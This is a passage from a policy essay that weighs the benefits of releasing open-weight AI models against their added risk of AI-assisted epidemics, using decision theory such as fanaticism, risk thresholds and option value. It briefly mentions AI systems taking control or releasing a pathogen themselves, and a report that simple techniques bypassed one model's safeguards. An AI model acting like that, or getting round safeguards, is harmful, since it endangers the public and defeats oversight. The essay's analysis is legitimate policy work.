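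Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to give zero consumption a utility of minus infinity. That assumption would require society to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. People accept small risks to their own lives, which suggests that they place a finite value on avoiding death. The distribution of historical collapses in consumption also did not seem to him to have a fat enough tail to produce the dismal result. He concluded that nobody had yet found a clear case of that result, though he agreed that rare events sometimes matter enormously.

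Epidemics caused with the help of AI do not meet the theorem's conditions if the loss is the number of deaths multiplied by a fixed value per death. The death of all 8.2 billion people alive, at $8.75 million each, would be a loss of about $72 quadrillion, which is finite but can still dominate the sum. Raising the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in a million would add an expected loss of $72 billion a year, nearly three times the $24.8 billion of latent savings. Counting future generations would make the loss even larger.

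Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea still applies to open-weight models despite Nordhaus's criticism. A limit on the loss makes the expected loss finite, but whether the benefits outweigh the risk may still depend on events too rare for anyone to estimate well.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a release decision is that a risk should affect a policy choice only if the policy can change that risk. Even if asteroids have a fat tail, the largest ones should not affect how much society spends on a programme that could not stop them. Likewise, the largest possible epidemics count against an open release only if the release makes them more likely. If only a state laboratory with hundreds of specialists could make a virus that kills a billion people, and such a laboratory would gain nothing from an open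 model, then the release would not increase the risk of that epidemic.

A fat tail also raises the value of other measures that limit large epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues estimated that spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year on vaccine factories and supplies would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion, compared with waiting for the next pandemic. At their 4% discount rate, the programme would cost about $7.4 billion a year, less than a third of the latent savings from open models. If it worked, it would limit natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones. People who worry about very large epidemics therefore have reason to support such defences, whatever they think of open weights.

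### Whether natural epidemics are a guide to deliberate ones

No deliberate epidemic on this scale has happened, so Righetti relied mostly on natural ones. This could overstate or understate the harm from an attack. An attacker may choose the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, but also wants it to spread, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Attacks are also less independent of one another than natural outbreaks, because an attacker who fails can try again and a successful attack may inspire others.

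Righetti's estimate already has a thinner tail than the historical data. He gave a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for a deliberate epidemic. Under a lognormal curve with that range, the chance of more than 100 million deaths is about 1 in 2,000, and such epidemics account for only about 3% of the average death toll. In Marani and colleagues' curve for historical epidemics, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people a year has a roughly 1 in 180 chance of killing at least 100 million a year.

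Forecasters seem to share this view. Those Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data would imply. He suggested that a virus that deadly may be much harder to design on purpose. This could change if AI models became able to help discover new viruses. For a scenario in which they can, he raised the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million and the top of the range from 10 million to 100 million.

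An earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 and described by Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives more mixed evidence. The biorisk experts expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, but their median forecast for uses with more than 100,000 deaths was zero. The superforecasters expected about 2 of the smaller events and 0.19 of the larger ones. In their forecasts, raising the death threshold a hundredfold makes attacks only about 11 times as rare, which is close to a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5. This comparison is rough because it adds together separate medians for states and other attackers.

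The same experts thought engineered pathogens were much more likely than natural ones to cause the very worst outcomes. They put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity at 3%, compared with 0.85% for a natural one. For human extinction, their median estimates were 1% for an engineered pathogen and 0.01% for a natural one. Superforecasters thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times less likely than the experts did.

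A median forecast of zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 is hard to reconcile with a 3% chance of a catastrophe thousands of times larger. The second forecast covers a longer period and includes accidents, which may explain part of the difference. Some experts may also have expected such attacks even though the median was zero. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of them for their interest in existential risk. Their answers are weak evidence of how likely very large disasters are, but they suggest that experts disagree about this far more than about ordinary outbreaks.

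### Whether the benefits have a heavy tail too

Rare successes might account for most of the benefit of open models, just as rare disasters account for most of the harm. Most research projects achieve little, but a few change medicine or industry. Users' savings on tokens measure only how much cheaper the work became, so they leave out the value of what it produced.

Vaccines show how large the benefit of a single success could be. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having the capacity to make 1.5 billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year ready three months earlier would have been worth $1.3 trillion. If an open release added 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a discovery that did as much good in a similar pandemic, the release's expected benefit would be $1.3 billion. That is slightly more than the highest estimate of what all users of open models save in a year. No one appears to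 have estimated how much any release changes the chance of such a discovery.

Open weights may not affect the two tails equally. A scientist who wants to design a vaccine can often use a closed model, perhaps with special permission, whereas a closed model's safeguards are meant to stop an attacker. In that case, withholding the weights would prevent more of the worst harms than of the best discoveries. The opposite could be true in fields where researchers need to examine or retrain the model.

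Risk aversion also limits how much gains can offset losses. In the utility formula that Weitzman and Nordhaus used, with α above 1, utility never rises above zero however rich people become, but it can fall without limit. A discovery that multiplies the world's income by ten is therefore much less than ten times as good as one that doubles it. An analyst should still count lives saved by a discovery in the same way as deaths from an epidemic, so the limit on gains from income does not reduce their value.

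The benefits most likely to have a heavy tail are therefore those that prevent other catastrophes. Greenblatt's case for release relies on such a benefit, because he expects open models to help researchers reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. An analyst who leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people because nobody can estimate them should also leave out catastrophes of that size that open research might prevent. Leaving those out would remove most of the support for Greenblatt's case.

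## Whether giving weight to rare catastrophes is fanaticism

If an open release raised the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in a million, the expected loss would be nearly three times the latent savings from open models. Many people distrust calculations that let such an unlikely event outweigh everything else. Philosophers call the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any moderate outcome that is certain.

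Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. In a release decision, the unlikely outcome is a disaster instead of a prize, and the certain loss from withholding the model is its value to users. A fanatic about harms would give up any amount of that value to avoid any chance of a disaster, provided the disaster was bad enough.

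A homeowner who insures against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire isn't a fanatic. She would be one if she were willing to pay the same premium however small the chance, even 1 in a trillion, as long as the possible loss was large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came up with the standard example and called it Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned this into a dialogue in which the mugger offers a reward instead. The victim, named after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, always chooses the option with the highest expected value. He also thinks that twice as many happy days are twice as good, with no upper limit.

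In a sequel, Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for his wallet. If Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day, he should hand it over unless he thinks the mugger's chance of delivering is below 1 in 10^18. It is hard to be that sure of anything, and even if Pascal were, the mugger could offer more, because he claims he can grant any finite number of days.

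Pascal's mugger offers only his word as evidence of his powers, and he can raise the promised reward to outweigh any doubt. But history shows that viruses can kill millions of people, and an epidemic's death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, so nobody can raise the stakes without limit.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

A consistent rule for refusing the mugger has drawbacks, though refusing him seems easy. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and cut the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person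 holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

Someone who accepts every swap of a ticket for one with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for almost the same view that Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower probability. The only way to avoid both is to say each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the rule that someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

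Timidity is harder to accept for disasters than when the prize is extra life, where it may sound like common sense. A timid government would regard a 1% chance of some epidemic as at least as bad as a 0.999% chance of a deadlier one, no matter how much deadlier. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about harms especially implausible. It would make sense if the badness of suffering had an upper limit, but they doubt it does, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

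Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 1-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, but would give up saving one life for the same chance of saving enough lives. Multiplying the lives in the second choice by 1,000 produces a choice like the first, yet the person's preference reverses. They could avoid this by refusing the gamble even when the alternative is the smallest certain benefit. But then, for some pair of almost identical probabilities between 1 in a million and certainty, they must judge a trivial benefit at the higher probability to be at least as good as an enormous benefit at the lower one.

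Wilkinson also objects that people who reject fanaticism may have to consider events they cannot change. If the badness of deaths levels off as their number grows, how much a new epidemic matters depends on how many people died in earlier ones. A government might then have to study the plagues of ancient Egypt before deciding whether to allow a model's release.

But fanaticism has strange results too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They also discuss the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for another turn.

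### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that a rational person doesn't have to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Nobody has time to work out an exact probability for every possible outcome, so Smith thinks any sensible rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would need a margin of error as well, so anyone who may ignore a chance of 1 in a million may also ignore 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually any chance, however large.

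Monton argues that because people live only once, expected value is a poor guide to very unlikely gambles. It is a good guide to the average result of many similar gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a 1-in-10^18 gamble. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life. He finds it less convincing for moral choices, because a great many people's choices affect how well the world goes, and the results of those choices average out. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value over a long series of decisions.

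These replies are stronger for epidemics than for extinction. An event with a 0.9% chance each year is more likely than not to happen within 77 years. If the chance were 1 in a million each year, that would take nearly 700,000 years. Extinction would also leave no later decisions to make up for the loss.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold can also depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. A 0.9% yearly chance of an epidemic is far above a threshold of 1 in 100,000. But if an analyst divides it among 1,000 equally likely combinations of virus and city, each has a chance of 0.9 in 100,000, and anyone following the rule would ignore them all. Dividing up time can have the same effect, because 0.9% a year is only about 1 in 970,000 an hour. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who follow such a rule become indifferent between a small risk and a much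 smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one, once the probabilities of both are below the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which uses the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given one, so splitting an epidemic into 1,000 kinds makes no difference. But its results still change abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 of a large enough prize can outweigh any certain benefit. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either to conclusions much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

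Tail discounting also fails when small risks add up. If each release adds 1 in 200,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic, a government that ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 would ignore the added risk every time. After 1,000 such releases, the added chance would be 0.5% a year. The government could avoid this by applying the threshold to its whole release policy instead of to each model.

People already give weight to some small everyday risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discarding tiny probabilities, discusses Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's examples of seatbelts and bicycle helmets. The chance of a fatal crash on any one trip is tiny, but over a lifetime of driving it is large enough to justify wearing a seatbelt. Wearing one therefore doesn't commit anyone to worrying about every 1-in-a-million chance.

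### Whether the risk from open models is Pascalian

The estimates for AI-assisted epidemics are far higher than the mugger's odds. Righetti's main scenario adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or 8.6% over ten years if nothing else changes. The table also shows smaller parts of the risk, and its rows for a single release assume that a closed model's safeguards would stop 80% of the added attacks and that an equally capable open model would appear six weeks later.

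| Source of the added risk | Added chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| All AI in Righetti's scenario, over ten years | 8.6% (1 in 12) |
| All AI in Righetti's scenario, in one year | 0.9% (1 in 111) |
| One open release in that scenario | 0.083% (1 in 1,200) |
| All AI of mid-2025, in one year, based on the novice trial | 0.013% (1 in 7,500) |
| One open release of a mid-2025 model | 0.0012% (1 in 81,000) |

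Every figure is above 1 in 100,000, the threshold Beckstead and Thomas use as an example. Other examples in the literature are as low as 1 in 10^30. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude only the last row, and only if a government judged each release separately.

Wilkinson cites evidence that feelings are an unreliable guide to whether a chance of about 1% a year is too small to worry about. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He calls it clearly foolish to ignore chances that large.

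Someone who thinks Righetti's estimate is too high should therefore dispute the evidence, for example by arguing that far fewer people would attempt an attack. The estimate may well be wrong, but if the true figure is anywhere near it, the charge of fanaticism is not a good reason to ignore the risk.

### How the answer changes with the cut-off

The charge of fanaticism has more force when the disasters are the very largest. A 1-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction means 8,200 expected deaths a year among people now alive, just over two-thirds of Righetti's headline increase of 12,000. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, the expected loss is about a million lives a year. Balfour uses this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* to construct a new version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying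 it relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a minuscule chance that one small action could affect it.

A sum that counts only people alive today is not fanatical in Wilkinson's sense, because the loss cannot exceed $72 quadrillion, the value assigned to everyone's death. An extinction risk below 1 in 2.9 million a year therefore cannot by itself outweigh $24.8 billion in yearly benefits. Adding a trillion future people lowers this threshold to about 1 in 356 million. If the number of future people has no upper bound, the threshold disappears and the sum becomes fanatical.

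The next table shows how much the answer can depend on the smallest chance an analyst is willing to count. It is based on the assumption that open weights cause a tenth of Righetti's increase, or 0.09 percentage points a year, and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. It also includes two invented figures for the risk that open weights add, a 1-in-50,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction.

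| Smallest yearly chance counted | Disasters in the sum | Expected deaths a year | Expected harm a year | Better choice if benefits are $1.23 billion | Better choice if benefits are $24.8 billion | Better choice if benefits are $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 0 | $0 | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | Epidemics averaging 2.5 million deaths | 2,250 | $20 billion | Withhold | Release | Release |
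| 1 in 100,000 | Also pandemics with 100 million deaths | 4,250 | $37 billion | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 1 in 10 million | Also extinction, counting people alive today | 12,450 | $109 billion | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1 in 10 million | Also a trillion future people | 1.01 million | $8.9 trillion | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

If the benefits are only what users of open models save now, ordinary epidemics are enough to justify withholding the weights, and rarer disasters don't change the answer. If the benefits are $24.8 billion, the answer depends on pandemics with a 1 in 50,000 chance. It depends on extinction only if the benefits are $50 billion. An opponent of release may therefore have to defend fanaticism if they accept the largest estimate of the benefits, but not if they rely on the first column of choices.

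### Whether there is evidence for the small probability

A small probability can have good evidence behind it. Someone who buys one of ten million tickets in a fair lottery knows that the chance of winning is 1 in 10 million. Pascal has no such evidence for the mugger's story, and gives it some probability only because he can't rule it out.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that this difference matters. Evidence is often too coarse to support any definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and in some of these cases there is good reason to round the probability down to zero. Rounding down for lack of evidence can exclude the mugger without excluding the lottery ticket, whereas a fixed probability threshold is arbitrary and would exclude both.

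By this standard, some disasters in the table are much better supported than others. For ordinary epidemics, analysts have a laboratory trial, a long history of natural outbreaks and records of how many people have the training, although the number of would-be attackers is mostly a guess. For a pandemic that kills 100 million people, the historical curve provides some evidence, but forecasters doubt that attackers could match it. For extinction, analysts have little except opinion, and the estimates of experts and superforecasters have differed a hundredfold. The 1-in-a-million figure could as easily be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, which would change the expected deaths from 8,200 a year to 820,000 or 8.

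This uncertainty is also a problem for rounding down. Evidence that can't distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from zero probably can't distinguish it from 1 in 10,000 either, so rounding to zero means choosing the figure most favourable to release. In Russell's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, which can raise an estimate as well as lower it. If one in a thousand analyses that find a risk negligible is badly wrong, the chance of such a mistake may matter more than the analyst's estimate of 1 in a million.

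An analyst could leave extinction out of the main calculation and state separately how likely it would have to be to change the answer. In the table's example with $50 billion in benefits, a chance of about 1 in 5.6 million a year would be enough. Readers could then see that the answer depends on a probability nobody can estimate, and whether they would have to put it above or below that threshold to reach each conclusion.

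Better evidence might also arrive before the worst disasters. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects a small attack, such as an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, to alarm governments into acting. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

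This argument is weaker for contagious viruses than for anthrax. An anthrax attacker who becomes slightly more skilled may kill slightly more people, but the first person to release a virus that spreads could go from killing nobody to killing millions. A government that reacted after the first attack also couldn't recall the models already in circulation, so early warnings would be more useful for preventing later model releases than for limiting the harm from earlier ones.

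### Rare disasters that open models might prevent

Supporters of open models can also point to unlikely disasters that open weights might prevent or soften. Open weights might help people resist a lasting tyranny, or keep essential services running if a few closed providers failed. Alexander thinks they could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" in a world that depends on AI.

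*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* also gives weight to a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. Greenblatt hopes that open models will make an AI takeover less likely, and he thinks even a small effect on that risk could easily outweigh everything else, because most deaths from AI will probably come from extremely powerful systems. If a takeover would kill everyone, open weights would have to lower its yearly chance by only about 1 in 82,000 to offset his estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year. But nobody has measured an effect that small, and there is no clear way to do so.

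Two opposite effects can cancel out when there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Pascal has no better reason to think that he will gain 10^18 happy days by giving up his wallet than that he will lose the same number, so he can ignore both possibilities. If there were likewise no better reason to think that open weights raise the chance of extinction than that they lower it, an analyst could leave extinction out of the calculation.

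Possible catastrophic harms and benefits cancel out only if the evidence favours neither side. If a release raises the chance of extinction by 1.1 in a million through one route and lowers it by 1.0 in a million through another, the difference is 820 expected deaths a year. A merely possible benefit also cannot cancel the better-supported risk of an ordinary epidemic. To offset the 2,250 expected deaths a year, a supporter of release would need evidence that open models prevent harm on a similar scale.

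Tyrannies have clearly killed millions of people, but it is much less clear that open weights would prevent one. A government that controls the data centres can stop its opponents from running the largest models, and it can use open models for its own surveillance. The claim that open weights protect against tyranny would be more credible if supporters could show that people under such a government could run useful models on hardware they already own.

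The failure of closed providers is easier to imagine, because Anthropic has already had to switch off two models for all its customers. Most users could turn to a rival company, so this would be disruptive but not catastrophic. It could become catastrophic if hospitals or power grids depended on a few providers and had no backup. But an older or smaller open model might be enough to keep essential services working, so providing a backup doesn't necessarily require publishing the most dangerous model.

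The software developer who writes as antirez argued in July 2026 that the first serious AI incident would very likely happen inside a leading closed laboratory, for instance while staff tested a new model. He considered open weights the mildest of the risks from AI. He may be right about where the danger is greatest, but the risk of a laboratory accident is a reason to release weights openly only if the release makes the accident less likely. If the laboratory would run the same test anyway, that risk is the same whether or not the weights are released.

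Some measures could reduce the danger of an epidemic without giving up whatever protection open models provide. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends starting with controls on the physical steps an attacker has to take, partly because these controls do not concentrate power and probably depend much less on whether models are open. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would be useful whatever probability an analyst assigned to extinction or tyranny.

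## Decision rules that do not rest on expected value alone

By expected value, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would rather take the certain loss. Their preference need not come from giving undue weight to tiny probabilities, because they may be just as cautious about a 1-in-10 chance. A government that shares their caution needs a rule other than expected value, and the rule it chooses can change whether it allows a release.

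To see how the rules differ, suppose a government must decide whether to allow open releases of models with the abilities in Righetti's main scenario. Open weights would bring $24.8 billion in benefits a year and add 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100, to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. At $8.75 million per life, the expected harm is $19.7 billion a year, so expected value favours release by $5.1 billion a year.

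### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a risk threshold, the highest probability they will accept for harm of a given size. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects such limits from several industries and discusses how to set them for AI. Unlike the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities, a risk threshold is an upper limit on acceptable probability.

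Many regulators have one limit for the risk to any single person and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The table applies some of these limits to the example.

| Limit | Highest level accepted | Level in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's yearly risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in 3.6 million | Allow |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the regulator | 1 in 1,100, with 2.5 million deaths | Forbid |
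| Dutch nuclear rule, extended to 2.5 million deaths | 1 in 6 quadrillion a year | 1 in 1,100 | Forbid |

The release passes the limit for individuals because 2,250 expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is a risk of about 1 in 3.6 million for each person. It fails the limits for large accidents by a wide margin. The Dutch rule is especially strict because an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, while under expected value ten times less likely would be enough. But the Dutch wrote their rule for nuclear plants, and even Righetti's estimate of the risk without AI would break it. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and the table shows that a government doing the same could justify either allowing or blocking the release.

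AI developers have also defined how much harm is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or seriously hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti says the $100 billion yearly loss in his main scenario would meet this definition, though his summary gives OpenAI's figure as $100 billion rather than hundreds of billions. His loss is also an average over many years, most of them without an epidemic, while OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm however unlikely it was, so OpenAI would have to add a probability to turn the definition into a risk threshold.

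OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That definition has no maximum probability either. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it assesses a model, and it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they did.

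A government could still use $100 billion as a limit on expected yearly harm. It would then allow the release in the example, and would do so even if the benefits were only $1 billion. It would forbid a release with $110 billion in expected harm even if the benefits were $1 trillion. Critics object to pure thresholds because such limits ignore benefits.

Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should consider benefits when setting a threshold, even if they ignore benefits when applying it. Maritime regulators did this by working out how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for open models, which help users partly by costing less. By that measure, a model used as much as its rival but sold at an eighth of the price would seem to do an eighth as much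 good.

Even a well-chosen limit will be wrong for releases with unusually large or small benefits, but it stops a company from deciding after a worrying test that the risk was acceptable all along. The company might still produce a lower estimate of the risk, which would be easy when Righetti's own range for the increase runs from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably.

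Regulators in many industries set two limits on risk. They forbid any risk above the upper limit and accept any risk below the lower one. Between the limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. For open models, this could mean removing information about dangerous biology from the training data, which costs little. Critics say this approach is vague and can stifle innovation.

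A government must also decide what a limit covers. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, then adopted a combined limit of 100 in a million. A combined limit for all open releases would likewise prevent many small increases in risk from adding up to a large one.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. It favours release here because it disregards the rise, from 0.15% to 0.24%, in the probability of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. Someone could still cause that epidemic even if every developer kept its weights private, so the worst outcome includes it either way, and with the release people at least have the savings.

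The rule would favour withholding the weights if releasing them could lead to a disaster worse than any possible without them, such as a virus that nobody could design using other tools. But supporters of openness could point to a worst case that results from withholding, such as a lasting tyranny that only open models could have prevented.

The precautionary principle is more flexible. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to show first that it is safe. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes advice close to these stronger versions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,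 which says that when catastrophic risks are present, developers should stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. The quoted advice does not mention benefits or say how likely the catastrophe has to be.

Özcan and colleagues propose a graduated version, in which developers may openly release more capable models as they demonstrate more safety. They suggest safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments for specific claims about a model's safety. They also warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe.

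The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, because restrictions create risks too. Withholding a model might slow medical research or leave hospitals less able to defend their computers. Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators, but he sees a case for it when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes or when their distribution has a fat tail. Even then, he is wary of precautions that impose very high costs or give up very large gains.

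The example meets these conditions only in part. Analysts can assign a probability to an epidemic, but their estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, and the historical data on deaths have a heavy tail. The loss from precaution is modest if the main benefit of open models is $24.8 billion in savings, about 0.02% of world output, but it could be enormous if open models are an important defence against another catastrophe. Sunstein's conditions therefore support precaution best for models that have dangerous biology skills and whose main advantage is a lower price.

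### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule that uses both probabilities and benefits but lets people give more weight to bad outcomes. She calls it risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and r(q) is the weight a person gives to that probability. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², which makes a 50% chance of winning $100 worth $25 instead of $50.

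In a release decision, let b be the yearly chance of an epidemic without open weights, p the chance they add, B the benefit and L the loss from an epidemic. If dollars measure utility, the release breaks even when:

B = L × [r(1 − b) − r(1 − b − p)]

With r(q) = q, the break-even probability is the usual B ÷ L, which is 0.113% for benefits of $24.8 billion and a loss of $21.9 trillion. With r(q) = q², it falls to about 0.057%, because a small added chance of disaster counts almost double. The added chance in the example is 0.09%, which lies between these two thresholds, so a government that maximises expected value would allow the release and the more cautious government would not.

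The break-even probability depends heavily on the shape of r. Someone who uses r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q) would value the 50% chance of $100 at $29, so they are slightly less cautious about a coin toss, but they give much more weight to small chances of disaster. If b is 0.15%, their break-even probability is 0.009%, about a thirteenth of the usual figure. A government therefore can't learn how much weight its citizens give to rare disasters by asking them about coin tosses.

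Defenders of expected value object that this caution leads to worse results over many decisions. A person who uses r(q) = q² would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, although taking that gamble a hundred times would almost certainly leave them richer. They can avoid the problem by judging the hundred gambles as a single choice. A government could similarly apply Buchak's rule to its whole release policy, but a single large epidemic could still outweigh decades of savings.

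### The value of waiting

Waiting is sometimes the best choice even for a government that maximises expected value. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for projects that would permanently alter a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. When a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, being able to decide later has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This applies to open-weight models because a withheld model can still be published later, while publication cannot be undone.

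Suppose the 0.09 percentage points in the example is an average of two possibilities, a 90% chance that open weights add only 0.01 points and a 10% chance that they add 0.81 points. Suppose also that a year of research would reveal which is true. The release would have a net benefit of $22.6 billion a year in the safe case and a net loss of $152.4 billion a year in the dangerous one.

Over two years, releasing now has an expected value of about $10 billion, or $5.1 billion a year. If the government waits a year, it gains nothing in that year. It then allows the release only in the safe case, which gives 0.9 × $22.6 billion, or about $20 billion. Waiting is better by about $10 billion. In general:

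gain from waiting = (q × D) − N

In this formula, q is the chance that the release is dangerous, D is the later loss that the government avoids if it finds out in time, and N is the expected net benefit it gives up while waiting. In the example, the option value (q × D) is $15.2 billion. The government gives up $24.8 billion of benefits in the first year but also avoids $19.7 billion of expected harm, so N is $5.1 billion.

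Waiting is worthwhile only if the research is likely enough to detect the danger. If it would do so only a third of the time, the option value would fall to about $5.1 billion and the gain from waiting would disappear. If it would reveal nothing, each year of waiting would cost $5.1 billion.

The option may also disappear while a developer waits. Waiting gains the developer little if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model first. The developer's own model also becomes outdated, and a price advantage that lasts less than a year may be gone by the time the research is finished. A government that decides for a whole class of models can gain more by waiting than a single developer can, though it can't make developers in other countries wait.

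### Staged release and structured access

A developer can learn more about a model without immediately publishing the weights by releasing it in stages, starting with a few groups, or by giving approved outsiders structured access that it controls.

Z.ai used both for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, Cornelißen (2026) reports on the German site KIberblick. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. By then, according to the company, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity.

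The delay gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little time to repair that many flaws and get users to install the fixes. In Commey's baseline, the best head start was 1.72 years, about 45 times as long. Anthropic found that simple techniques often bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards, but it published this finding on 29 September, a month after the weights came out. If outside testers had reported the problem during the two-week delay, Z.ai could still have changed its plans.

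For biology, a short first stage would be useful mainly as a test, because a vaccine would take far longer.

The table shows what each form of access keeps and loses compared with full release.

| Form of access | Benefits kept | Benefits lost | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
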